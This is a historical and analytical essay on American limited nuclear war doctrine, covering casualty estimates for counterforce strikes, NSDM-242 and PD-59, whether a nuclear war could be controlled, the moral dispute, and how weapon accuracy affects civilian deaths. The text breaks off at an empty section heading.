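Drell and von Hippel illustrate the effect of wind speed with Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, which had 150 Minuteman silos. They suppose two one-megaton surface bursts on each silo and a wind blowing east. At 20 miles an hour, the zone in which fallout would kill half the people indoors reaches the Illinois-Indiana border. At 60 miles an hour, it reaches Virginia. The lethal area would cover about 2 percent of the continental United States. There were also five other Minuteman bases and three smaller Titan bases.

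### The Pentagon's revised figures

The Pentagon sent new estimates in July 1975. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published them in *Analyses of effects of limited nuclear warfare*, and the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976) tabulates them. Each attack in the table below uses two warheads against each of the 1,054 silos.

| Targets | Main assumptions | American deaths |
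|---|---|---|
| Silos only | 550 kilotons each, both airbursts | Under 4 million |
| Silos only | 550 kilotons each, one airburst and one surface burst | 5.6 million |
| Silos only | 3 megatons each, one airburst and one surface burst | 18.3 million |
| Silos only | 3 megatons each, both surface bursts | About 20 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | One airburst and one surface burst, good shelter | 3.2 million |
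| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Two airbursts, poor shelter | 6.7 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Two surface bursts, very poor shelter | 16.3 million |

The second and third rows have the same targets, number and height of explosions, winds and shelter, and differ only in the yield of the warheads. Raising the yield about five and a half times, from 550 kilotons to three megatons, more than triples the deaths, from 5.6 million to 18.3 million.

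The larger warheads would also destroy 80 percent of the silos instead of 42 percent, so a Soviet planner would have a good military reason to choose the attack that killed 13 million more people.

When the Pentagon added the 46 bomber bases and two submarine bases to the silos as targets and assumed good shelter, it estimated fewer deaths than from most of the attacks on silos alone. The yields may also differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows how easily an optimistic assumption about shelter can hide the deaths that a longer target list would add.

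The Pentagon also considered attacks on five air bases from which heavy transport aircraft would supply a war in Europe. One 200-kiloton warhead on each base would kill a total of 70,000 people, and one 1.2-megaton warhead on each would kill 210,000. The attacker could still target all five bases with the larger warheads and reduce deaths by about a third, to 135,000, by moving the aim points off center, a method called offset targeting.

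These numbers cast serious doubt on Schlesinger's first estimate. The highest was about 25 times his 800,000, although it was for a much heavier attack. The Pentagon should also have been less surprised than it seemed. Kent's 1964 study had estimated that 6,400 megatons on military targets would kill a tenth of the population even if everyone had shelter. Two three-megaton warheads on every silo come to about 6,300 megatons, and the new estimates were that such an attack would kill 8 to 10 percent of the population.

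Drell and von Hippel concluded that a strike causing relatively few deaths would be militarily insignificant, and that any strike that did real damage to American forces would kill very large numbers of people. Even after the heaviest attack on silos, more than 200 land-based missiles would survive, along with submarines at sea and bombers on alert. "Insignificant" is a little strong for an attack that destroys 42 percent of the silos, but about 600 missiles would remain in the other silos, and the Soviets would have had no obvious gain.

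They took their main death estimates from the Pentagon, so their article is not a fully independent check on it. But they also drew on calculations that von Hippel had made with Henry Kelly and Richard Garwin for the Senate committee in September 1975. They thought the official numbers were almost certainly serious underestimates, because those numbers left out deaths from the collapse of medical care and food supply and from cancers in later decades.

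### The 1979 report

At the committee's request, the Office of Technology Assessment followed the panel's review with a much broader study, *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). An appendix collected estimates that government agencies still considered valid. The figures below are for Americans who stay where they are after a Soviet first strike.

| Soviet targets | Low estimates of share killed | High estimates of share killed |
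|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | 1–3% | 8–10% |
| All strategic nuclear forces | Under 1–5% | 7–11% |
| Nuclear forces and other military targets | 14–23% | 26–27% |
| Nuclear forces, other military targets and the economy | 35–50% | 59–77% |

The figures for silos use the same warheads and heights of burst as the Pentagon's 1975 estimates, so they repeat those estimates rather than confirm them. For an attack on all nuclear forces, the Office of Technology Assessment attributed the spread in estimated deaths to different assumptions about fallout shelter. The share of the population killed ranges from below 1 percent, if everyone has a protection factor of at least 25, to 11 percent, if everyone has a factor of 3. In a population of about 220 million, 11 percent is about 24 million people, slightly more than the 20 million the report's summary gives as a possible maximum.

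Deaths rise sharply in the next row, where a strike on both the nuclear forces and "other military targets" kills at least 14 percent of the population, more than the worst estimate for a strike on the nuclear forces alone. In these studies, the other military targets included state capitals and emergency operating centers. An attacker could hit every state capital and still describe the whole attack as military, much as SIOP-62 had been four-fifths military when measured by its aim points.

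Schlesinger was right that an attack on nuclear forces would kill far fewer people than an all-out war, but he had suggested a difference of a hundredfold or more. If a counterforce strike killed 20 million Americans, an attack that also hit the economy would kill roughly four to eight times as many. OTA thought a nation might endure 20 million deaths, since countries had survived wars and epidemics on that scale. It also warned that no government could confidently predict the results of a limited attack, even if the war went no further.

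Evacuating the cities would not necessarily help. The estimates were 5 to 7 percent for an evacuated population and 3 percent if 90 percent of people stayed put and used adequate shelters. An attack on nuclear forces would leave most city buildings standing while fallout spread over the countryside, where the evacuees would have little protection.

The number of weapons is also a poor measure of how limited a strike is, because a small attack could kill a great many people, depending on its targets. OTA estimated that ten Soviet missiles, each with ten warheads, aimed at American oil refineries would kill about 5 million people, nearly as many as the 2,108 warheads in the Pentagon's lighter mixed attack on silos. A comparable American attack, with smaller warheads, would kill about 1 million people in the Soviet Union.

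The American strike killed fewer people partly because Soviet refineries tended to be farther from housing. The same imbalance appeared in attacks on missile silos, where American strikes would kill at most 4 percent of the Soviet population. Most of the difference came from the larger Soviet warheads and from the assumption that the Soviets struck first, which left fewer American weapons for the reply. A Soviet government could therefore choose its targets with as much restraint as Washington and still kill many more civilians.

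The dispute continued into the 1980s. Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel returned to Schlesinger's claims in *The Consequences of "Limited" Nuclear Attacks on the United States* (1986). A technical report on casualties from blast, heat and fallout supported their paper.

### Whether small options made war more likely

Senator William Proxmire opened a hearing in April 1976 by saying that experts disagreed completely about the new policy. Some believed it lowered the threshold for using nuclear weapons and others believed it strengthened deterrence, but Proxmire said it "can't be both ways".

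A president who has a small nuclear option may be better able to deter a small attack, because the enemy believes he might use it. But if a crisis comes anyway, he may also be more willing to use nuclear weapons. Schlesinger emphasized the first effect, while William Foster, a former head of the US arms control agency, emphasized the second in a statement to Proxmire's committee. Foster argued that the idea of a limited nuclear war was an illusion that made the consequences appear less unacceptable and so weakened deterrence.

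Whether small options save lives depends partly on how often limited wars grow into all-out ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without small options the chance of nuclear war in some period is 1 percent, and that any such war kills 120 million Americans. Expected deaths are then 1.2 million. Suppose that with small options the chance of war doubles to 2 percent, but a war that stays limited kills 15 million. Expected deaths are the same under both policies if 43 percent of limited wars grow into all-out ones, and small options increase expected deaths if more do.

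Replacing 15 million deaths with Schlesinger's 800,000 raises that break-even point only to about 50 percent. On these assumptions, the dispute over casualties matters less than whether a limited war could be controlled. The dispute still mattered politically, because an official who expects 800,000 deaths will find a limited strike much easier to recommend than one who expects 15 million.

Drell and von Hippel objected on more technical grounds to the accurate weapons Schlesinger wanted. They agreed that a president should have flexibility but pointed out that he already had it. He could fire any one or any hundred of his weapons, and a new system would soon let crews reset a Minuteman III's targets in 36 minutes. For a small reply to a small attack, an air base or a supply depot would be an adequate target. Schlesinger also wanted a better ability to destroy hardened silos, but that ability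 would be most useful in a first strike, as Soviet officers had argued in 1963.

The Soviets had particular reason to worry, since about three-quarters of their deterrent force was on land-based missiles, compared with about a quarter of the American force. In a crisis they might fire first or decide to launch on warning, which means launching missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Limited nuclear options were intended to give leaders more time, but they could leave them with less if they led to launch on warning. Foster saw American officials drifting toward that policy too, and he thought 15 to 20 minutes was far too short for a president to decide.

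Schlesinger replied that there should be "no perceived asymmetries" between the two sides' forces. If the Soviets could threaten American silos, the United States needed a comparable ability. American officials also said they would limit deployment of the new weapons for the time being. This was a reasonable answer to the charge that Washington alone was upsetting the balance, but it did not reduce the danger in a crisis, which gets worse when both sides have vulnerable missiles. Several former officials and scientists, including Morton Halperin and Herbert York, endorsed the Federation of American Scientists' proposal to negotiate away both countries' land-based missiles instead. That would also have removed the targets that would produce most of the fallout if attacked.

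The administration never made its civil defense program match the strategy. Its lowest estimates of civilian deaths depended on people reaching good shelters and staying there. Gerard Smith, who had led the American team in the first strategic arms talks, told Proxmire's committee that the strategy would need a major civil defense program to be credible. Yet the administration proposed cutting the civil defense budget by about 25 percent in 1976. Paul Nitze, who had questioned Kaysen's plan in 1961, thought an effective program was politically impossible for the moment. He feared that the Soviets could strike American forces and then hold the unprotected population hostage to prevent retaliation.

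Other officials played down the change. In June 1975, after reports that the Air Force was training for limited nuclear war, a White House briefing note (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975) described flexibility in using strategic weapons as "not new". SIOP-63 had already offered a choice of attacks, but strikes small enough to serve as signals were new. In the spring of 1977, the Carter White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether to keep or cancel NSDM-242. They replied in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) that the basic aim of current doctrine was to deter conventional or nuclear attacks and attempts at coercion. Later administrations kept NSDM-242's general approach.

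### The Soviet response

A selective strike could work as a signal only if Soviet leaders understood it. Schlesinger's remarks drew comment in Moscow and Washington, some of it highly critical, and the Soviet government did not publicly adopt his idea. American specialists disagreed about whether Soviet commanders were privately moving toward something similar.

Lambeth (1978), in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine*, found that published Soviet doctrine stressed initiative, surprise and shock, and assumed that some recognizable form of victory was possible if deterrence failed. He described one American school of thought that held that Soviet officers meant what they wrote, and another that held that their writings were a military wish list and that the political leaders who would make the decisions accepted mutual deterrence. Lambeth thought there was some truth in both and warned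 against treating the doctrine as a master plan. Foster drew a firmer conclusion from similar evidence. He wrote that Soviet doctrine did not discuss limited nuclear war, and that it was a large assumption to expect Soviet leaders to adopt the idea in the middle of a war.

McConnell disagreed. He argued that around the start of 1971, Soviet statements began to point to a limited option for intercontinental war, in which the attacker would first strike military forces and hold back from cities. If he was right, Soviet planners had begun considering the main idea of the no-cities doctrine about three years before NSDM-242, despite having ridiculed it in the 1960s. He explained the change by saying that Moscow could plan only for all-out war in the early 1960s and gained other options as its forces improved.

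This fits what Soviet officers had written in 1963 about weapons determining targets, and Soviet weapons were much better by the 1970s. But McConnell's method calls for caution, because he believed that Soviet writers often described their own intentions by attributing them to the West. A Soviet article condemning American plans for selective strikes could therefore count as evidence that the Soviets had such plans themselves. It might be, but an analyst who reads denunciations this way will have trouble finding evidence that he is wrong.

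Nitze expected less Soviet restraint than McConnell did but more than Foster did. He could imagine the Soviets starting a controlled nuclear war by attacking important military targets and sparing urban industry, if they thought war was unavoidable. Some of the papers circulated by Proxmire's staff supposed that they might instead hit industry and spare military targets, which Nitze could not imagine. He therefore thought that a small strike on refineries, meant as a signal, did not fit Soviet ideas about the purpose of war.

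Even a Soviet government that had privately accepted Nitze's kind of war would have had difficulty showing its restraint. An attack on the silos alone, using three-megaton warheads, would have killed about 18 million Americans. The president would have had to recognize the attack as limited while fallout spread across the Midwest.

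## Whether limits could hold, and the moral dispute (1977 to 1991)

In March 1977, two months after Jimmy Carter became president, his National Security Adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that most of the limited options Nixon had ordered three years earlier were still "massive in both direct and collateral damage". The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes the memorandum. Carter asked his Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, how a president would conduct a limited nuclear war and whether the command system would survive one. Brzezinski later passed on the answers in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*.

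The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that spring that the main way to limit damage was to control escalation, and that limited options supported this. Limiting damage now depended mainly on getting the Soviets to stop. The Chiefs added that national leaders would direct a nuclear war themselves, and that this arrangement's effectiveness depended almost entirely on survivability.

### The countervailing strategy

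On 25 July 1980, Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which replaced NSDM-242. *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, in the Office of the Historian's collection, outlines a "countervailing strategy". The United States would deter the Soviet Union by ensuring that Soviet leaders could foresee no outcome they could plausibly call a victory. If deterrence failed, American forces had to fight well enough to deny the Soviets their war aims, while leaving room to negotiate an end to the war.

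The directive told planners to cover four kinds of military target:

- nuclear forces and stores of nuclear weapons
- military command posts, communications and intelligence
- all other military forces, including those on the move
- industry that directly supports military operations in wartime

A president could put "the major weight of the initial response" on "military and control targets". Separate options covered the Soviet political control system and general industry, and he could carry these out at once or withhold them for a long time. A substantial reserve force had to survive to maintain the threat of the withheld attacks. Planners also had to limit collateral damage to cities, withholding strikes where appropriate, but only to the extent that they could still destroy the target.

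On paper this was closer to McNamara's 1962 proposal than NSDM-242 had been. Brzezinski (1980), in *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, told Carter that NSDM-242 had emphasized most what the Soviets would need to recover after a war, meaning cities and industry. Schlesinger's 1974 instructions partly support him. They called for the largest attacks to do moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the economic base for war.

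Brzezinski had a reason to exaggerate the change, though, because he wanted Carter to take credit for the third transformation of American doctrine since 1945. At about the same time, Brown told an audience at the Naval War College that the strategy was "not new". The National Security Archive sides more with Brown. It says the SIOP had always given priority to military targets and had provisions for leaving out urban and industrial ones unless Moscow had attacked American cities. SIOP-62 had no such provision, but the option to spare cities that planners wrote into SIOP-63 had evidently survived the years of assured destruction.

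### Headquarters in cities

The emphasis on command posts came from a review that Leon Sloss, a former State Department official, led for Brown and finished in November 1978. Sloss's group concluded that the Soviets had a "concept of victory, even in nuclear war" and planned to survive such a war with forces that could dominate the postwar world. To destroy their hope of victory, the group argued, the United States should threaten the forces and command system that the Soviets would need to win.

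The premise was probably wrong. Later studies cited by the Archive found that Soviet military leaders had no working definition of victory and little confidence that their country would survive. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, suspected this in September 1980. He pointed out that a Soviet analyst who read American military writing could easily conclude that Americans believed in victory too.

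Most governments keep their ministries, general staff and main communications in the capital. A plan that gives priority to control targets therefore sends weapons to Moscow, and to other cities with important headquarters, even if nobody targets housing. The guidance for SIOP-63 had kept such headquarters out of the first group of targets, but PD-59 made military command posts part of the first response.

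The directive kept the political control system separate, so a president could in principle destroy the Soviet general staff and spare the Soviet government. But the general staff's building was within a mile of the Kremlin, and an official in Moscow who survived the first explosion would have had little reason to think the Americans were sparing either the government or the city.

Newspapers learned of PD-59 within two weeks of its signing, and critics quickly found this weakness. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left "to turn off the war" if the United States destroyed Soviet command centers. Shulman, who had not been shown the directive, worried that threatening Soviet leaders would make them feel more vulnerable and the nuclear balance less stable. Leaders who expect to die in the first half hour have a strong reason to fire early, or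 to let subordinates fire without them.

Both critics had a stronger case than they knew, because one part of the directive did not leak. PD-59 said that the United States would not rely on launching its missiles on warning of an attack, but it told planners to give the president that option. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, and his colleague Jasper Welch called the option "operationally a very dangerous thing" and tried to keep it out, but Brown insisted on it. American warning systems had raised a false alarm of nuclear attack in November 1979 and another in June 1980, according to the Office of the Historian. The second came only weeks before Carter signed the directive.

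### What has to survive

In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball made the best-known case that nobody could control such a war. Lin's *long... paper on controlling nuclear war* (1983) condensed Ball's argument for an online discussion group on arms control.

Ball began by arguing that assured destruction requires only that a small part of a country's force survive and that somebody send one order. Any extra radio or headquarters is a backup. Controlled response needs far more, because particular weapons have to hit particular targets at particular times, and leaders have to see the results and talk to both their own commanders and the enemy. Each new piece of equipment also allows new options, which planners then write into the war plan. The plan comes to depend on nearly everything working, so the extra equipment no longer serves as a backup.

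For both sides to go on sparing cities, each would have to keep at least four things:

| What has to survive | What it is for | How strikes on command posts endanger it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with authority | Deciding to hold fire and accepting terms | They may be inside |
| Communications | Passing on the order to hold fire, and negotiating | Many links run through the posts |
| Sensors | Seeing which targets the enemy has hit and which he has spared | Data may reach nobody who can use it |
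| A reserve force | Keeping the enemy's cities hostage | Weapons may survive without orders |

The American system was weak in all four. It had four fixed command centers on the ground, about as vulnerable as missile silos. The American terminals of the hot line, the direct link to Moscow, were only in those centers. The president's airborne command post was harder to hit, but it had little room for staff or computers. It would also have to land eventually, and by then the airfield might have been destroyed.

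Satellites had detectors so sensitive that burning natural gas temporarily blinded two of the satellites in 1975. The ground stations that controlled them were few, expensive and unprotected. A nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that can burn out electronic equipment. Long cables and large antennas collect it efficiently. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere had prevented anyone from testing the whole system against it.

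Ball estimated that the Soviet Union could attack American command posts, their support facilities and satellite stations, and set off a few explosions at high altitude, with only 2 percent of its warheads. The command system would then be unable to handle enough information for a coordinated, measured response. If the Soviets had the 7,000 warheads that Schlesinger had warned of, 2 percent would be 140. Ball thought they were unlikely to hold back from such an attack, since their doctrine had always emphasized strikes on command systems. American planners were now emphasizing such strikes too.

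His claim was narrower than some later ones. He did not think a few explosions would bring down the whole system, or that American forces would fail to receive an order to retaliate. According to Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, he allowed that carefully conducted attacks to show resolve might have a "salutary effect", but he did not believe control could last beyond "several tens" of weapons. After that, a president would again have to choose between a massive attack and none.

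John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution took the argument further in "Nuclear Decapitation". Decapitation means destroying an enemy's leaders and command system so that its forces cannot act together. Steinbruner regarded the command system as the weakest part of American deterrence, and saw that this weakness gave each side a reason to attack the other's command system first. *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (Steinbruner 1986) discusses the burdens that modern forces put on the people in charge, including the lack of any precedent for their situation. Ball had made the related point that leaders who expect to lose contact with their weapons will want to use them while they can, even if the weapons are safe under the sea.

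Brzezinski warned President Carter in secret about much the same weaknesses in the US command system that analysts described in public. There is some reason to discount the more alarming public accounts, because people who wanted money for command systems had an interest in saying the systems would fail. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote that officials had started discussing command systems openly because many of them thought the subject would otherwise never get attention. Analysts had then described the problem "in lurid detail", and some suggested that the United States could not retaliate at all. Brzezinski told the president that the country probably could not survive a well-planned attack on its command system, pass authority to a third or fourth successor, and still retaliate in a coordinated way. A new directive, PD-58, was meant to fix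 this, but Brzezinski expected the system to remain doubtful until someone had built and tested the replacement.

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the four requirements are. Both sides need all four, so eight things must survive. If each has a 95 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that all eight survive is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66 percent. At 90 percent each, it falls to 43 percent, and at 80 percent, to 17 percent. In a real war the failures would tend to come together, since one warhead could kill the leaders and cut their communications. All eight would therefore be somewhat more likely to survive than this calculation suggests, but a strike on a single headquarters could end the restraint.

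### Some chance or none

Defenders of limited options could argue for them without showing that a nuclear war was likely to stay limited. Brzezinski argued at a meeting in April 1979 that if the only nuclear war the United States could fight was an all-out "spasm war", such a war became more likely. According to a White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the directive would help convince allies and the Soviets that Washington would not be paralyzed "between cataclysmic options and capitulation".

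Kissinger had been hopeful about the Soviets too. *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?* (Costlow, 2023) quotes him as saying that they had no unlimited urge to escalate and would be "looking for excuses not to". He also saw the difficulty for Washington, which wanted Moscow to fear that a war might get out of hand but also wanted to make sure that it did not.

Odom gave the most detailed picture of a war that stayed limited. In March 1980 he wrote that leaders on both sides would realize how vulnerable they were and how scarce their weapons had become, and would not want to "waste" warheads on cities. He expected strikes, then "panic and confusion", then "days and weeks" of searching for targets worth hitting. He wanted reconnaissance systems that could find a moving army, guide a strike onto it and report the damage, which officials called "look-shoot-look". Brown had tried this in an exercise,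 which Odom described as "chasing general purpose forces in East Europe and Korea with strategic weapons".

A weakness in Odom's reasoning is that the war he envisioned would last for weeks and depend throughout on the satellites, ground stations and staffs that Ball expected to be lost at the start. A commander who could no longer find moving divisions would still know where the cities were. Odom may have been right that a government with few weapons left would save them, but it might hold them in reserve to threaten the other side's cities, which would at least be a kind of restraint. Brown, who helped write the directive, did not expect a nuclear war to stay limited.

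The basic reply still has force, because once a nuclear war has begun, a president who can stop after ten warheads is better off than one who can't, even if stopping works only one time in five. The objection is that having small options could make war more likely in the first place. In the example given earlier, small options that doubled the chance of war cost lives overall if more than about two in five limited wars grew into all-out ones. If each part of the command system were 95 percent likely to survive, about a third of wars would lose some part of it. At 90 percent, more than half would. Whether the options save lives can therefore depend on a fairly small difference in how likely radios and bunkers are to survive, and nobody had evidence that precise.

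But the reply does not support early attacks on command posts. If the purpose is to keep some chance of stopping the war, the people who can order a stop should be among the last targets. PD-59 accordingly let a president withhold attacks on Soviet political leaders, but it targeted the military command, which would have to pass on the order.

Ronald Reagan's administration kept most of the approach. National Security Decision Directive 13, which replaced PD-59 in October 1981, stated that if a nuclear attack came, the United States and its allies "must prevail". Odom thought it followed PD-59's general direction with less understanding of what was needed. Neither directive was tried in a war, and Costlow still considers it an open question whether a nuclear war could stay limited.

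### Deaths foreseen but not intended

Even a war that stayed limited could kill millions of people near military targets. Just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight, bears on whether a government may plan for such deaths. It applies two tests to an attack. Discrimination forbids attacking civilians directly. Proportionality forbids an attack that does civilians more harm than its purpose can justify, even if nobody intends the harm.

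Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, tried in the 1960s to describe a nuclear deterrent that passed both tests. He ruled out attacks on cities. But he argued in essays collected in *The Just War* (1968) that a war against military forces would unavoidably kill many civilians nearby, and that this prospect would deter any government from starting one. The attacker would foresee those deaths without intending them. Ramsey's deterrent could therefore do without McNamara's threat to hold cities hostage and still have most of its effect.

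The political philosopher Michael Walzer objected in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Ramsey's strategy depended on civilian deaths that Ramsey said were not intended. If attacks on military targets killed few civilians, they would not deter in the way Ramsey wanted. Walzer held that a strategist who counts on these deaths is responsible for them. He also thought that deaths on this scale would be out of all proportion to the military value of the targets. He regarded the threat to kill civilians as wrong, but did not conclude that the United States had to disarm. He thought governments might have to keep making the threat for the time being, because the danger without it was so great.

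Walzer's argument is stronger, at least about planning. One way to test what a planner intends is to suppose that the civilians leave. A planner who wants to hit only the airfield would welcome their departure, but for one following Ramsey's theory it would be a setback, because the threat would lose much of its power. An enemy could weaken the threat in the same way by building his bases far from any town.

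American officials had faced a version of this test. Brzezinski told Carter in 1980 that, according to CIA studies, dispersing even part of the Soviet population might leave tens of millions more people alive after the first attacks. He added that changes in American targeting could not significantly reduce that number. The remark suggests that somebody had at least considered whether they could, which an analyst with no interest in killing civilians would have had little reason to do. But it is a single sentence in a long memorandum, and it does not show that anyone adopted the idea.

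### Sixty targets in Moscow

The American Catholic bishops entered the dispute with a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. They adopted it on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9, according to the United States Catholic Conference's official summary. The letter condemned any first use of nuclear weapons and any use of them against population centers, even in retaliation for the destruction of American cities.

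The bishops were less categorical about limited retaliation. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening and could make precise decisions under stress, whether commanders could keep to discriminate targeting, and whether computers would make mistakes. Most of these were Ball's questions. They also asked whether deaths would still run into the millions, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that meaningful limits were possible.

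The bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", as a step toward disarmament. Their conditions would have ruled out both halves of McNamara's proposal. A government could not hold cities hostage, because it could not intend to kill the innocent even as part of a strategy to prevent war. A large attack on military forces would probably fail the test of proportion, and the ability to make one could tempt the other side to fire first. The bishops accepted possession of the weapons but expressed "profound skepticism" about any use of them. They never explained clearly what a government could then threaten to do, which left a president with few credible threats.

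Reagan's officials had followed the drafting closely. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* reports that they won two changes to the final draft, one of which recorded the officials' opposition to targeting civilian populations. The letter says the officials gave an assurance that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such" or deliberately use nuclear weapons to destroy population centers. The bishops thought this met the test of discrimination, at least in principle.

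They then gave a figure that shows how little the assurance covered. They had been told that the SIOP identified 60 "military" targets within the city of Moscow, out of 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Planners did not necessarily mean to hit every target they identified, and 40,000 was several times the number of American long-range warheads. One weapon could also destroy more than one target. In SIOP-62 each aim point covered about three and a half installations. If the same ratio held in Moscow, destroying all 60 targets would have taken about 17 weapons.

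Even 17 weapons would kill too many people for the assurance to hold as a promise about who would live. The Pentagon's 1970s estimate of blast deaths from a one-megaton warhead near a populated place implies that 17 would kill between 850,000 and 1.7 million people. The true number could be lower, because many American warheads were smaller than a megaton and neighboring explosions would kill some of the same people. It could also be higher, because Moscow had about eight million inhabitants and was far more crowded than the area around an American shipyard.

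The officials hardly disputed this. They told the bishops that they hoped to keep a nuclear war limited but were prepared to retaliate massively. They also agreed that any substantial exchange, even one confined to "military" targets, might kill almost as many people as a deliberate attack on cities. Their predecessors had been franker in private. At the meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was what really deterred Moscow, though Brown disagreed. According to the National Security Archive, everyone present understood that targeting industry meant killing civilians.

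So the assurance probably described accurately where planners put their aim points, but a resident of Moscow could infer almost nothing from it about his chances of survival. The bishops refused to excuse an attack that killed a million people "because they happened to live near a 'militarily significant target.'" They attributed much of the problem to the mixing of military facilities with homes and workplaces, and thought a government made the problem worse if it deliberately put military targets among civilians. American planners could withhold an attack on Moscow only by leaving all 60 targets alone, including the headquarters that PD-59 required them to cover in the first response.

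## Accuracy, law and the present doctrine (1991 to 2026)

In the late 1980s Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, discovered that Strategic Air Command's plans for sparing Soviet cities left most of the city centers open to attack. Civilian officials had asked for an option to spare targets inside cities, including military ones, in the first attacks, so that Soviet leaders might still agree to stop. But the planners had defined an "urban area" as the part of a city where 95 percent of its people lived, which excluded most of the center because few people live among government offices. Dill and Sagan (2025) describe the episode in *Creeds and Contestation*, a history of American nuclear planning that draws on nine interviews with former officials.

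After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, engineers made nuclear weapons far more accurate, and military lawyers began to review the war plans. Both changes made it look more feasible to use the weapons without destroying cities.

### Smaller warheads, closer to the target

The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2016) have made the boldest claims for accuracy. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, they argue that a country can now hope to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and that it can choose weapons that would cause almost no fallout and far fewer deaths.

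Ten years earlier they had modeled what they considered the hardest case, an American first strike on Russia. They used the same models that Cold War analysts had used to show that such an attack would fail. These models use the accuracy and yield of each warhead and the hardness of each target to calculate the chance of destroying the target, then count the weapons that survive. The results now suggested that an attack could destroy even Russia's large arsenal. A summary of their argument from Harvard's Belfer Center puts the chance that one submarine-launched warhead destroys a hardened silo at about 90 percent, up from about 9 percent.

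The reason accuracy saves lives is mostly geometry. Let R be the distance within which a warhead destroys a particular target, and C the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. A standard approximation for the chance of destroying the target is:

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

R grows only with the cube root of the yield. A warhead that lands five times closer to the target can therefore destroy it equally often with 1/125 of the explosive power (5 × 5 × 5 = 125). The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic connecting them is correct.

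| | High-yield surface burst | Low-yield airburst |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 600 kilotons | 4.8 kilotons |
| C | 500 feet | 100 feet |
| R | 1,000 feet | 200 feet |
| Chance of destroying the silo | 94% | 94% |
| Radioactive fission products | 100 units | 0.8 units |
| Area in which blast wrecks houses | 100 units | About 4 units |

The smaller warhead also causes little local fallout if it explodes high enough. But a very hard target may require a burst so low that the fireball touches the ground. The table also leaves out how burst height affects blast damage to houses.

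Real weapons have improved by more than this. Sagan and Weiner (2021), a political scientist and a lawyer at Stanford, compare the first Polaris missile with a recent American bomb, the B61-12. Polaris had a yield of 600 kilotons and a C of 5,900 feet, so half of its warheads would have landed more than 1.1 miles from the target. The B61-12 has a C of less than 100 feet, and its yield can reportedly be set as low as 2 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's.

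Lieber and Press calculated that an attack on China's silo-based intercontinental missiles would have a better than 95 percent chance of destroying them all and would kill fewer than 700 people. China had few such missiles at the time. For comparison, the calculations that Schlesinger took to the Senate in September 1974 put the deaths from an attack on American silos at about 800,000.

Larger forces are harder to eliminate. The Belfer Center's example is an arsenal of 200 hardened silos. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, firing one at each silo would leave about 20 intact. Firing two at each would leave two on average, with only a 13 percent chance of leaving none. Firing three at each, or 600 in total, would raise that chance to about 82 percent. These figures assume that failures are independent, but jamming or bad weather could cause many warheads to miss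 at once. Kennedy and McNamara had rejected a disarming strike because a few Soviet weapons might survive it, and greater accuracy does not remove that worry.

### Trucks, submarines and capitals

All these figures assume that the attacker knows where the targets are. Suppose a satellite sees a missile on a truck ten minutes before a warhead arrives. At 30 miles an hour, the truck could be up to five miles away by then. If a five-kiloton warhead can wreck it from one mile, the attacker needs about 25 warheads to cover the area the truck could have reached, or a single warhead with five times the reach, which requires 125 times the yield. Using the larger warhead gives up everything that accuracy gained in the table. Lieber and Press rightly count tolerance for a moving target as a reason to prefer nuclear to conventional weapons, but that tolerance comes from the same blast that kills bystanders.

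Better missile guidance doesn't help find submarines at sea, which must be located before they can be destroyed. Lieber and Press describe a broad American effort to neutralize enemy nuclear forces that includes anti-submarine warfare, missile defense and cyberattacks. But Sagan and Weiner regard Russia's force as too large and too well protected for a disarming strike to succeed.

Accuracy also gives much less protection to people who live beside a target. A five-kiloton bomb on a ministry would spare most of a capital but kill thousands of people in the surrounding streets. The low death tolls depend on remote targets, as Kaysen's estimate did in 1961.

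A president might not choose the least deadly weapon available. Sagan and Weiner cite a report by the analyst Ankit Panda that American planners in 2017 assigned twenty submarine-launched nuclear warheads to North Korea's known long-range missile sites. Some planners had moderate confidence that conventional weapons could destroy all but one of the sites. The nuclear option evidently appealed to planners because it offered a "very high probability of success".

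Another danger is that a strike that kills fewer people is easier to order. Lieber and Press worry more that the enemy will be tempted to use nuclear weapons. They argue that a leader who is losing a conventional war to the United States faces prison or death, so he may use them to force a stalemate. Accurate American weapons might persuade him to accept exile instead, or limit the damage if he refused. But he would also know that those weapons could disarm him, and he might fire before they did. Leitenberg notes that the effectiveness of a counterforce attack depends partly on whether the country under attack launches on warning or waits for the attack to land. Lieber and Press acknowledge that American efforts to neutralize other countries' deterrents threaten those countries, and that many countries could protect their forces much better given time. Their argument is therefore strongest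 for a surprise attack on a small, exposed force, which is also when an attacker would be most tempted to strike.

### What Washington has promised about civilians

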